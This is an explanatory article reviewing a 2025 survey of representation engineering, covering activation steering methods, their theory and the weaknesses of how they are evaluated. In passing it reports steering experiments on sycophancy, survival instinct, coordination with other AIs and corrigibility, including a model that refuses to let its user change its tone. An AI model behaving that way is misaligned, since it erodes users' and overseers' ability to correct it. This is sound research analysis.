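# The 2025 survey of representation engineering by Bartoszcze and co-authors: evaluation gaps, reliability problems and risks

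## What the survey reviews and how it was made

Representation engineering is a family of methods for finding how a language model represents a concept such as honesty in its internal computations, and for using that to monitor the model or change its behaviour. Zou and colleagues introduced the name in 2023 for their own methods, which they applied to features such as honesty and emotion, and recent papers such as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) still credit them with it. In February 2025, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues posted a survey of the field, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*. The survey describes about forty methods, then explains what is wrong with how researchers test them, how reliably they work and what else they damage in the model.

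### How steering works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called the activation, which becomes the input to the next layer. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. Activation steering changes the activations during this process, usually by adding another list of numbers, the steering vector, which is meant to represent one concept or behaviour. It doesn't change the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. The case for adding a vector rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode concepts as directions in the space of possible activations. The hypothesis has a weak form, which covers some concepts, and a strong form, which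 covers all of them.

The recipe that matters most here is Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It starts from contrast pairs, meaning two inputs that differ in the target concept and in as little else as possible. One of their questions concerns corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people change it. The question tells the model that people would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and asks whether it consents. Answer A is yes, answer B is no. The researchers run the model on the question twice, once with the letter A at the end and once with B, and record the activation at that letter in a chosen layer *L*. They subtract the second activation from the first, do the same for hundreds of other questions, and average the differences:

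$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c_+) - a_L(p,c_-)\big]$$

Here *D* is the set of pairs, *p* is the question, *c₊* is the answer that shows the behaviour, *c₋* is the opposite answer, and *a_L* is the activation at layer *L*. To steer the model on a new input, they multiply the vector by a number α, the intervention strength, and add the result at the same layer, at every token after the user's prompt:

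$$a'_L = a_L + \alpha v$$

The sign of α determines whether the model is pushed towards the behaviour (positive) or away from it (negative). *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) writes the two steps as a single formula, but the construction is the same.

Averaging keeps the differences on which the pairs agree and mostly cancels those on which they disagree. In a made-up case where activations have only two numbers, if one pair gives a difference of (0.8, −0.2) and another gives (0.6, 0.4), the average is (0.7, 0.1). At a strength of 2, steering then adds (1.4, 0.2) to each activation. Averaging does not remove a difference that all the pairs share, however, and the answer letter could easily be one. Panickssery and colleagues note that activations always separate by whether the last token was A or B, so the effect of the letters cancels only if A is the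 matching answer about as often as B.

The choice of layer also matters. In the two Llama 2 chat models that Panickssery and colleagues steered, activations began to separate by behaviour, and not just by answer letter, about a third of the way through the layers. To choose where to add the vector, they tried every layer at strengths of 1 and −1 on 50 questions that they had not used to build it. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the model with 7 billion parameters (weights) and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the one with 13 billion. One of their vectors was for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal, the smaller model's reply is that this is a great idea if the vector is added at layer 13 with a strength of 2, but a polite refusal to recommend the diet if the strength is −2.

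Other methods differ mainly in how they obtain the vector and where they add it. Activation Addition, an older method, uses a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate". *ReFT* (2024) describes a method by Zou and colleagues that pairs prompts at random, takes the differences and keeps the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. For concepts with no obvious opposite, *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) uses only examples of the desired behaviour and subtracts a general average activation from their average. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) leaves most of the layer unchanged and shifts only the attention heads whose activations best predict whether a statement is true. Attention heads are the components that carry information between tokens. Bartoszcze and colleagues write ITI's vector as the weights of a classifier,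 but Panickssery and colleagues, whom the survey cites, describe it as the same difference of means that CAA uses.

CAA's construction, a plain difference of means, is old by the field's standards but still serves as a baseline. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (October 2026) beats it by up to 151% with its own method. According to the paper, the plain average also picks up incidental topics and writing styles, which then appear in the steered text.

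Researchers judge whether steering worked either by the model's choice among fixed answers or by open-ended evaluation, in which a person or another model rates text that the steered model writes freely. An anti-steerable example is an input on which steering moves the model away from the intended behaviour. Capability loss is the drop that steering causes in the model's performance on unrelated tasks. To see how far steering has changed a model at all, one can compute the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between its next-token probabilities with steering, *P*, and without it, *Q*:

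$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token *x*. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose the unsteered model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each. The divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms) whether steering moves them to 0.9 and 0.1 or to 0.1 and 0.9. So it measures the size of the change but not whether the change was the intended one.

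### The early promise

Much of steering's appeal is that it acts while the model runs, so a user can switch it on for one request, turn it up or reverse it without retraining. Panickssery and colleagues made a CAA vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning the same model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two, so the vector took less than a quarter of the processor time. Six of the forty methods in the survey's table lack this advantage because they modify the model itself, by fine-tuning, retraining or similar means.

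Bartoszcze and colleagues also value steering because people can interpret it. A steering vector has a label, such as "honesty", while the weight changes from fine-tuning do not. But the label is only as accurate as the pairs of examples used to build the vector. The survey gives the example of a "truthful" vector built mostly from simple sentences, which might push a model towards simple sentences without making it more truthful.

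Then there are the reported gains, which fall mostly under three heads:

- On truthfulness, the survey credits CAA and several later methods with reducing hallucinations, the false statements that models produce with confidence. Researchers mostly built these vectors from one part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite false answers, and tested them on the rest of it. That is evidence of improvement on questions of the same kind, and rather less about others.
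- The most striking safety figure belongs to circuit breakers, a method that redirects the activations leading to a harmful answer. On Llama 3 and Mistral 7B it cut harmful outputs by more than 90 percent under a range of attacks.
- For personalization, the survey singles out Bi-directional Preference Optimization, which tunes the vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead of simply subtracting activations. It scored above CAA on every personalization task on which its developers compared the two.

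### The survey as evidence

The survey has nine authors, two of them at the company Wisent AI. Its acknowledgements list support from AI Safety Camp, a programme for safety research projects, and from a scholarship at the University of Warwick. Wisent publishes a free, open-source framework that works on a model's activations to stop harmful outputs and hallucinations. In a job advertisement, Wisent also lists an editable chatbot for consumers and a diagnostics platform for businesses, all built around representation engineering. Lukasz Bartoszcze, the survey's first author, wrote Wisent's launch post, which offered an app for steering models. So at least some of the authors had a business reason to want these methods to work. That is more reason to be cautious about the survey's optimism than about its criticisms, which go against that business interest.

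The survey's centrepiece is a table of forty methods that lists the part of the model each one changes, its goal and a mark for its performance. The mark reflects whether later research found the method less effective, whether it makes the model's text less fluent, and how wide a range of concepts its inventors tested it on. The marks are best read as informed opinion, because Bartoszcze and colleagues did not run the forty methods on the same model and task, and they give no rule for weighing the three considerations. The first consideration also favours little-studied methods, because a method that nobody has retested cannot be marked down for a poor retest.

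A proper ranking would have been hard to produce from the published papers in any case, because their methods vary so much. According to the survey, researchers have built steering interventions from as few as one contrast pair and as many as 10,000 examples. Some add the vector at a single middle layer, usually the 15th or 16th in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, while others add it at every layer. Some steer only the first token of the answer, some steer every token equally, and some reduce the strength as the text goes on. Reported strengths range from 0.25 to 4, but these multipliers cannot be compared directly, because doubling a vector's length and halving its multiplier leaves the intervention unchanged.

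Most of the experiments used Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a few used models with 13 billion or the larger Mixtral. The survey acknowledges this limitation and recommends studies of bigger models, because the best layer, and perhaps the linearity of the representations, may depend on size. The focus on small models leaves a large gap in the evidence about the frontier systems of late 2026.

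The survey does not describe how its authors found their papers or why they included some and left out others, so a reader cannot tell whether the forty methods are nearly the whole field or just the part they happened to know. The bibliography also contains errors. The survey credits *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, by Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), to three other people, and the identifier it gives for one paper on CAA belongs to *Exploring and Improving the Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023).

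A second survey appeared in the same month, and both groups describe theirs as the first. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers. They set out their search process and inclusion criteria, and recorded the same items for each paper so that they could count, for instance, which models researchers use most and how many samples they need. This makes their survey the better source on how common something is in this literature. They also define the field more sharply, counting only methods that modify a model's intermediate representations without fully replacing them. That excludes activation patching, in which researchers swap in activations from a different run to see which parts of the model matter. Bartoszcze and colleagues include it among their forty methods.

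Wehner and colleagues are also more positive in tone than Bartoszcze and co-authors. They find that representation engineering tends to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning and tends not to degrade a model's capabilities strongly. Yet their list of what must improve before people can use it in practice largely matches the criticisms in the other survey: reliability, behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, long texts, steering several concepts at once, and keeping general capabilities intact.

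This agreement does not amount to two independent findings, because both surveys draw on the same body of experiments and the people involved overlap. Daniel Tan and David Krueger, two of Wehner's co-authors, also helped write the critical studies of steering that Bartoszcze and colleagues rely on most when discussing reliability and evaluation. Wehner and Bartoszcze had also worked together on an earlier paper about protecting models against harmful fine-tuning. The agreement does suggest that people who know this literature well read it in a similar way, but whether that reading is correct depends on the experiments.

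Bartoszcze and co-authors grant that much of the earlier criticism of representation engineering still holds: steering often lowers performance on other tasks, researchers choose many settings ad hoc, and it is unclear how to evaluate the results reliably. But they think newer techniques already ease some of these problems, and none looks fundamentally unsolvable to them. Under the heading of standardization, they list four problems: researchers share no standard way to evaluate steering, have not systematized settings such as strength and layer, lack a theory of why and when interventions work, and cannot predict well how a steering vector will generalize to new inputs.

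## What theory says about when steering should work

No theory yet lets researchers work out which vector to add for a given concept and model, at which layer and how strongly. Existing theoretical results partly explain why steering works for some concepts and fails for others.

### Which concepts are directions

Adding a fixed vector makes sense only if the concept corresponds to roughly the same direction wherever it comes up. Bartoszcze and colleagues find good support for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that some concepts are represented as directions. The oldest evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent single words as lists of numbers. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". In language models, simple linear classifiers can recover parts of speech, names, places and times from the activations. Bartoszcze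 and colleagues doubt the strong form, which holds that all concepts are represented this way, and conclude that there may be no intervention that works for every concept.

Later work weakens one of the survey's counterexamples, a model trained on the board game Othello. The model's activations seemed to encode the board in a non-linear way, but Nanda and colleagues found the board with linear classifiers and changed the model's moves by adding the matching vectors, as Braun (2025) recounts in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun's thesis has a better counterexample from small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. In these networks, a short and a long activation along the same direction can represent different concepts, so increasing the steering strength would switch to a different concept instead of strengthening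 the original one.

Linearity alone is not enough for steering. Braun says a direction should ideally also stay the same across contexts, give more of the concept the further one moves along it, and leave other concepts unchanged. He considers it almost certain that some concepts in language models don't meet these conditions, but thinks enough concepts come close for steering to be useful.

### Why changing one concept disturbs others

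The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions. Each activation in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to each other. If the model represents more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap.

When concept directions overlap, steering one concept also shifts others. Suppose the directions for politeness and agreement have a cosine of 0.1, so they are nearly at right angles. Adding a vector of length 10 along politeness also moves the activation by 1 along agreement. One such shift may do no harm, but a model with thousands of concepts will have many of them. Bartoszcze and colleagues therefore expect steering to somewhat reduce capability and coherence, and two vectors added together to strengthen or cancel each other in ways that are hard to predict.

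In one example of such side effects, Zou and colleagues found that steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests. However, a shortage of dimensions may not be the cause. Braun points out that some concepts naturally occur together. Toxic text, for example, is usually negative in tone, and a cleaner vector would not fully separate toxicity from negativity. Superposition is a reason to expect side effects, but we can't use it to estimate their size.

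### The length of activations

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, raise a different objection to adding vectors, which is that it usually changes an activation's length. They measured activations in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that those in the same layer have nearly the same length, whether they come from true or false answers. For example, an activation of (3, 4) has length 5. Adding (0, 1) gives (3, 5), with a length of about 5.8. Adding (0, 6) instead gives (3, 10), with a length of about 10.4, which is far from any length the later layers received in training.

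A weak intervention keeps the activation vector's length about right but may change little, while a strong one can produce gibberish. Pham and Nguyen illustrate this trade-off with Inference-Time Intervention on Llama 2. At the recommended strength of 15, the intervention changed whether the model's answer was right on under 9 percent of TruthfulQA questions, mostly for the better. At 200, it did so on 34 percent, but it spoiled more correct answers than it fixed, and accuracy fell below that of the unsteered model.

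Pham and Nguyen's remedy is to rotate the activation. Turning (3, 4) to point the same way as (3, 10) while keeping its length at 5 gives about (1.4, 4.8). On Llama 2, their method reached 52 percent accuracy, against 34 percent for Inference-Time Intervention and 30 percent without steering. Preserving length may not explain the gain, because the method also trains a small network to choose the angle for each activation and edits only activations that a classifier marks as untruthful. When they removed the angle network and only reflected activations, which also preserves length, accuracy fell to 30 percent. A cleaner test would add an ordinary steering vector and then rescale the result to the activation's original length, but their baselines don't include this.

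Bartoszcze and colleagues also describe this property slightly inaccurately, as similar lengths for inputs with similar meanings, and suggest using it to detect whether a model has understood something. Pham and Nguyen found similar lengths throughout a layer, for both desirable and undesirable answers, so similar lengths are not evidence of similar meaning.

### Benefit and cost as strength grows

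Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived how the benefit and the cost of steering should grow with its strength. They measure alignment as the probability of an answer that shows the desired behaviour minus the probability of one that doesn't, which gives a score between −1 and 1. Helpfulness is the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question, for instance one about medical genetics. They make three assumptions:

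- The change that steering causes in the model's last layer is proportional to the strength.
- On questions about the target behaviour, that change favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one by at least a fixed margin.
- On unrelated questions, it shifts the scores of the likeliest answers at random, without favouring right or wrong ones.

The first two assumptions give a lower limit on alignment:

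$$B(r) \ge \tanh\big(\Delta\lambda r + \operatorname{arctanh}(B_0)\big)$$

Here *r* is the strength, *B₀* the alignment score without steering, Δ the margin, and λ how far the last layer moves per unit of strength. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight in the middle and flat near −1 and 1. So alignment rises roughly linearly at first, unless *B₀* is very close to −1, and then levels off near 1.

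The loss of helpfulness follows from the third assumption. Steering raises the scores of some wrong answers and lowers the scores of others, so most of the effect cancels. But a model exponentiates scores to turn them into probabilities, so the raised answers gain slightly more weight than the lowered ones lose. If steering adds 0.1 to the score of one wrong answer and subtracts 0.1 from another, it multiplies their weights by 1.105 and 0.905, which average 1.005. With shifts of 0.2, the average is 1.020. Doubling the strength therefore makes the average gain about four times as large, so helpfulness falls with the square of the strength.

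This makes steering worthwhile when it is weak but not when it is strong. Suppose a strength of 0.5 gains 10 points of alignment and loses 1 point of helpfulness. A strength of 1 then gains 20 and loses 4, and a strength of 2 gains 40 and loses 16. At higher strengths, alignment has little left to gain while helpfulness keeps falling towards zero. In Wolf and colleagues' tests on two versions of Llama 2 13B, a strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive, with a modest loss of helpfulness.

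The quadratic loss of helpfulness at low strengths is more an observation than a proven result. The theorem on helpfulness gives only an upper limit, and with typical values from the paper, this limit stays above the model's unsteered performance until a strength of about 3. The assumptions can also fail. For example, a vector for caution might push medical answers consistently in one direction rather than at random. The second assumption cannot hold on an anti-steerable example. Wolf and colleagues present guaranteed alignment as an advantage of steering over prompting, but the guarantee depends on that assumption.

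Bartoszcze and colleagues report both the quadratic loss and a finding that CAA at a single layer showed no visible deterioration at strengths above 1. These results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because a quadratic curve is almost flat near zero. The strengths are also on different scales. Wolf and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 and add vectors at a range of layers, while CAA adds one vector at its original length. As Braun notes, Panickssery and colleagues saw text quality fall at large multipliers, so "no visible deterioration" can apply only to moderate ones.

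### Which vector to add

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a theoretical reason to prefer CAA's plain average. They ask which single vector, added to the activation of each undesired answer, brings it closest on average to the activation of the matching desired answer. If closeness means squared distance, the solution is the mean difference:

$$\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$$

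Here *h₊* and *h₋* are the activations for the desired and undesired answers. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Zou and colleagues used, finds the direction along which the differences between them vary most, and that can be the wrong one. Suppose four contrast pairs give the differences (5, 2), (5, −2), (5, 1) and (5, −1). All four share a shift of 5 in the first number, and their mean is (5, 0). But only the second number varies, so PCA returns (0, 1), at right angles to the shift that matters.

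This objection applies to PCA as Im and Li define it, but less to other versions. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version that randomly flips the sign of each difference before the analysis. In the example, the first number is then sometimes 5 and sometimes −5, which makes it the main source of variation, so PCA finds the right direction. Zou and colleagues paired their prompts at random, which has much the same effect.

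In Im and Li's experiments on Llama 2 7B, the mean difference, the method that theory favours, performed best on all seven behaviours in multiple-choice questions. For corrigibility, the average probability of the intended answer was 86 percent with the mean difference, compared with 64 percent with PCA and 79 percent with a vector taken from a classifier. When the model wrote freely, which is closer to ordinary use, the mean difference performed best on only four behaviours, and the classifier vector performed best on the other three.

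The theorem also doesn't cover inputs on which the model already behaves as intended. Im and Li tested these separately and found that the mean difference made results worse for all seven behaviours, by as much as 53 percentage points for survival instinct. That makes sense, because the vector moves activations from the undesired side to the desired side, so it pushes activations that are already there too far. The theorem implies that a steering strength of 1 is best, but Im and Li still chose the strength by testing six values from 0.5 to 3.

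The ranking that Im and Li found may also differ outside text. Bartoszcze and colleagues write about language models, but they cite findings from vision networks as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. If image models also encode concepts as directions, adding a vector should work there too. Later experiments on images give this some support, but they don't reproduce that ranking. In *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, PCA performed best on pictures with added noise or blur.

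### Predicting where steering will fail

A mean difference can be computed for any set of contrast pairs, even if the pairs have little in common. Braun tested whether he could predict from the pairs whether steering would fail, using CAA on Llama 2 7B and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about a different behaviour. His first measure is how closely the individual differences align with their average. For example, the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), and so do (1, 3) and (1, −3), so both sets give the same steering vector. But each difference in the first set has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with that vector, compared with only 0.32 in the second. His other measure is how far apart the desired and undesired activations lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

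Steering was more reliable for behaviours that scored higher on either measure. Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. He concludes that the method itself causes the unreliability, because adding one vector is too simple an operation for concepts that the model represents non-linearly. The correlations are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, and they come from a single model. Still, both measures take little compute and can be calculated before steering.

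*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a single vector must fail. Suppose the desired activations form two clusters, at −4 and 4 on some axis, and the undesired ones sit at 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the mean difference is zero and CAA does nothing, even though the groups don't overlap. The paper's method instead moves each activation towards the nearer cluster.

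Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a different explanation for uneven results. They treat a model as if it held a belief, in the sense of a probability, about which concept applies, such as whether it should answer as a psychopath. Examples in the prompt act as evidence, and steering changes the prior, the probability before any evidence. In log-odds (the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against), the two effects simply add up:

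$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

Here *c* is the concept, *c′* its absence and *x* the prompt. Steering changes the first term on the right, and examples change the second. A vector that adds 1 to the log-odds raises the probability from 1.8 to 4.7 percent if the model starts at −4, which hardly anyone would notice, but from 38 to 62 percent if it starts at −0.5. The same vector can therefore seem useless on one prompt and decisive on another, and a small increase in strength can suddenly flip the behaviour.

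On Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. In their main tests, however, Bigelow and colleagues used only five personas with yes-or-no answers, picked partly because the model learns them quickly from examples. Wolf and colleagues' limit on alignment, rewritten in log-odds, also rises in proportion to steering strength. But if steering adds the same amount on every input, it can never push some inputs the wrong way, so anti-steerable examples need another explanation, such as the disagreement between contrast pairs that Braun measured.

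### Searching for settings

None of these results determines the settings a researcher should use, which helps explain why published settings vary so widely. Bartoszcze and colleagues report that adding more examples requires extra processing and improves accuracy only slightly. Braun settled on 250 pairs per vector after checking how quickly the vector stabilises.

Researchers disagree more about which layers to steer. One search that the survey cites found that a single middle layer works about as well as all layers together, while another found that the best layer differs by concept and by model. Function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital, work better in early layers. Methods also differ in which tokens they steer. Each steered token influences the tokens after it, so the effect of a constant push can build up over a long answer. To avoid this,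 some methods steer only the first token or gradually weaken the push.

The fallback is to try many combinations of layer and strength and keep the best. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, searches every second layer from a quarter to four-fifths of the way through the model and, for methods that add a vector, every whole-number strength from −3 to 3. For a model with 32 layers, this gives about 60 combinations per vector. So a vector that takes five minutes to build can need dozens of test runs before anyone can use it. Because the best layer varies, a new concept or model may need a new search.

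## Experiments on whether steering produces the intended behaviour

Searching for the best layer and strength requires a score to maximise, but researchers have not agreed on one. This is Bartoszcze and colleagues' main complaint about testing in the field. Most papers report only how a model's results change on a particular dataset. Truthfulness papers often use only the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, while safety papers use various benchmarks, including BeaverTails, AdvBench and HarmBench. Many papers do not test the vector on inputs that differ from those used to build it.

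### What a test should measure

The survey takes much of its criticism from Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They argue that a good test of steering has four properties:

- The model writes freely, as it would in ordinary use, instead of choosing between A and B.
- The score reflects the probabilities that the model gives to different words, and not only the text it happened to produce.
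- Scores for different behaviours are comparable. Counting words like "bride" can show that a model talks more about weddings, but no such word list exists for honesty.
- The score compares the steered model with the unsteered one. Pres and colleagues grant that most tests already do this.

They illustrate the first property with a corrigibility vector in Llama 2 7B Chat. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions, told the model never to let its user change it. The steered model answered yes when they asked it to authorise a more formal tone and offered the answers A and B. When they repeated the request without the two options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. Bartoszcze and colleagues cite the paper as finding that multiple-choice tests overstate success. But this example is one request with one sampled answer in each format. Panickssery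 and colleagues had already tested free-form answers for seven behaviours, and GPT-4's ratings of those answers moved in the intended direction for all seven.

Bartoszcze and colleagues misread another of the paper's examples. Pres and colleagues told the model to think long-term, added a vector for myopia (short-sightedness), and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The answer began "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". Without steering, none of the ten most likely next words favoured taking the car now. With steering, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" had another 0.16 between them. The model happened to pick "latter", so the text looked as if steering had failed. Bartoszcze and colleagues conclude that the difference between steered and unsteered output came from sampling luck, not a fundamental shift.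 In fact, steering moved more than half of the probability to short-sighted words, and sampling luck hid this shift.

For their main test, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite. They then measured how steering changed the normalised log-likelihood of each answer in Llama 2 7B Chat. Their strictest figures cover the quarter of answers on which the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour was weakest. On these, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) raised the log-likelihood of truthful answers by 0.08 and lowered that of false ones by 0.08. Subtracting CAA's hallucination vector gave smaller improvements of 0.03 and 0.04.

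CAA's myopia vector was meant to favour short-sighted answers. It made them less likely by 0.02 but lowered far-sighted answers by 0.05, so the gap between them moved 0.03 in the intended direction, compared with 0.16 for ITI. The corrigibility vector did about as well on the hardest quarter of the answers, but its effect vanished across three quarters of them. CAA therefore had some effect in this test, but a weak one. Pres and colleagues also admit that the test doesn't fully meet their own first property, because GPT-4 wrote the answers and Llama might never have produced them.

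Bartoszcze and colleagues also recommend several checks, drawn partly from research on linear representations. Researchers should raise the steering strength step by step and check that words expressing the concept become more probable. They should check that word pairs expressing the same change, such as "king" and "queen", differ in a consistent direction, and that steering one concept does not affect causally separate ones. They should also test whether the steering vector can detect the concept in text, and measure fluency alongside the intended effect.

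### Examples that move the wrong way

An average can hide inputs on which steering backfires. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked for these inputs with CAA on 40 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they took the model's score for the intended answer, before its conversion to a probability, and subtracted the score for the other answer:

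$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-)$$

They computed *m* at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the question's steerability. For example, if *m* rises from −1 at a strength of −1 to 1 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 1. A question with a negative slope is called anti-steerable. The model can still choose the intended answer to such a question, as it does when *m* falls from 5 to 4.

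Steerability varied widely between examples of every behaviour. In several datasets, almost half of the examples were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. Most examples in one corrigibility dataset clustered around a high value, while those in the myopia dataset formed two separate clusters. If half the examples in a dataset had a steerability of 2 and half had −1, the average of 0.5 would look like a modest success even though half the examples were anti-steerable.

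Some of this variation comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced both the answer letters and the words "Yes" and "No" across their contrast pairs, which keeps the letter out of the steering vector. Models were still easier to steer towards one letter or word than the other. The favoured letter was B in a dataset on corrigibility and A in one on self-awareness. In some datasets, the letter or word explained much of the variation between examples, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

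Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, for example by telling the model to show the behaviour or to avoid it. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts mostly kept working, although steering was weaker on average. The rank correlation between steerability on the old and new prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors carried over somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. Bartoszcze and colleagues call this relationship strong, but Tan and colleagues call it weak. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and how well vectors carried over was only −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen.

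The survey also reports that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model. Behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen too, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on changed ones. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 70B showed similar agreement. These results support the survey's claim for average steerability under CAA. The support is weaker for reliability, since the correlation between Llama and Qwen in how much steerability varied within a dataset was only 0.47. Because every model answered the same questions in the same format, the results also can't distinguish behaviours that are hard to steer from badly written questions.

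This experiment does not support the survey's other claim, that steering vectors transfer across architectures and model sizes. Tan and colleagues built a separate vector for each model and compared the scores; they never moved a vector from one model to another. The same behaviours can be easy to steer in two models that represent them along unrelated directions. The survey's evidence for transfer comes from the paper on Bi-directional Preference Optimization, a method that trains its vectors. Another method it describes, ConTrans, first has to convert the vector to fit the second model's activations. Transfer is therefore possible in some cases, but it is not a general property of CAA vectors.

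### Results across many models

In a wider test, *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found that results can depend heavily on the model. They tried three methods, not including CAA, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. The researchers show the model several pairs, such as countries with their capitals, record its activations, and insert the result into a prompt that has no examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, while a task vector replaces a layer's whole activation.

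Da Silva and colleagues compared function vectors and task vectors with a prompt containing five worked examples, on 11 tasks such as finding antonyms and translating words. With default settings, function vectors reached 90 percent of the prompt's accuracy in only 20 percent of the combinations of model and task. Searching over layers, strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52 percent, but required testing about 2,000 settings per task for a model with 32 layers. Task vectors reached the same threshold in 35 percent of combinations. These figures are optimistic because they use the best setting found for each combination. However, task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, which is consistent with the survey's claim that representation engineering works better in larger models.

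The third method, DoLa, changes the model's word probabilities by contrasting the final layer with an earlier one. It doesn't edit activations, so its results are weaker evidence about steering, but they show how a finding can depend on the first model tested. DoLa's developers reported results only for the original Llama family. In the retest, DoLa raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 26 to 32 percent for that family's 7B model and from 23 to 26 percent for Pythia, but accuracy stayed the same or fell for the other eight models. Da Silva and colleagues also found a scoring error in the original work. Correcting it lowered DoLa's score on another TruthfulQA measure from 0.64 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 without DoLa.

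### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Bartoszcze and colleagues say that prompting steers a model less powerfully than representation engineering, and that CAA outperforms system prompts. The original comparison is more mixed. Panickssery and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B Chat 50 multiple-choice questions per behaviour and measured the average probability of the answer that matched it:

| Behaviour | Neither | Steering | Prompt | Both |
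|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopia | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Steering did better than the prompt on four behaviours and worse on three. Adding steering to the prompt improved results on five and made them slightly worse on two. This is stronger evidence for combining steering with prompts than for replacing prompts.

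The survey says that steering can achieve more than fine-tuning can, but Panickssery and colleagues tested only one short fine-tuning run on multiple-choice answers. When added to fine-tuning, CAA pushed three of seven behaviours further in both directions, but positive steering for refusal made the fine-tuned model refuse less. CAA's one clear advantage was that steering for or against sycophancy carried over from multiple choice to free answers, while fine-tuning did not.

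*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gives a much less favourable picture. It tested methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction and work the concept into an answer of up to 128 tokens. Another language model gave each answer separate marks of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a low mark on any one pulls the score down. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. For each steering method and concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

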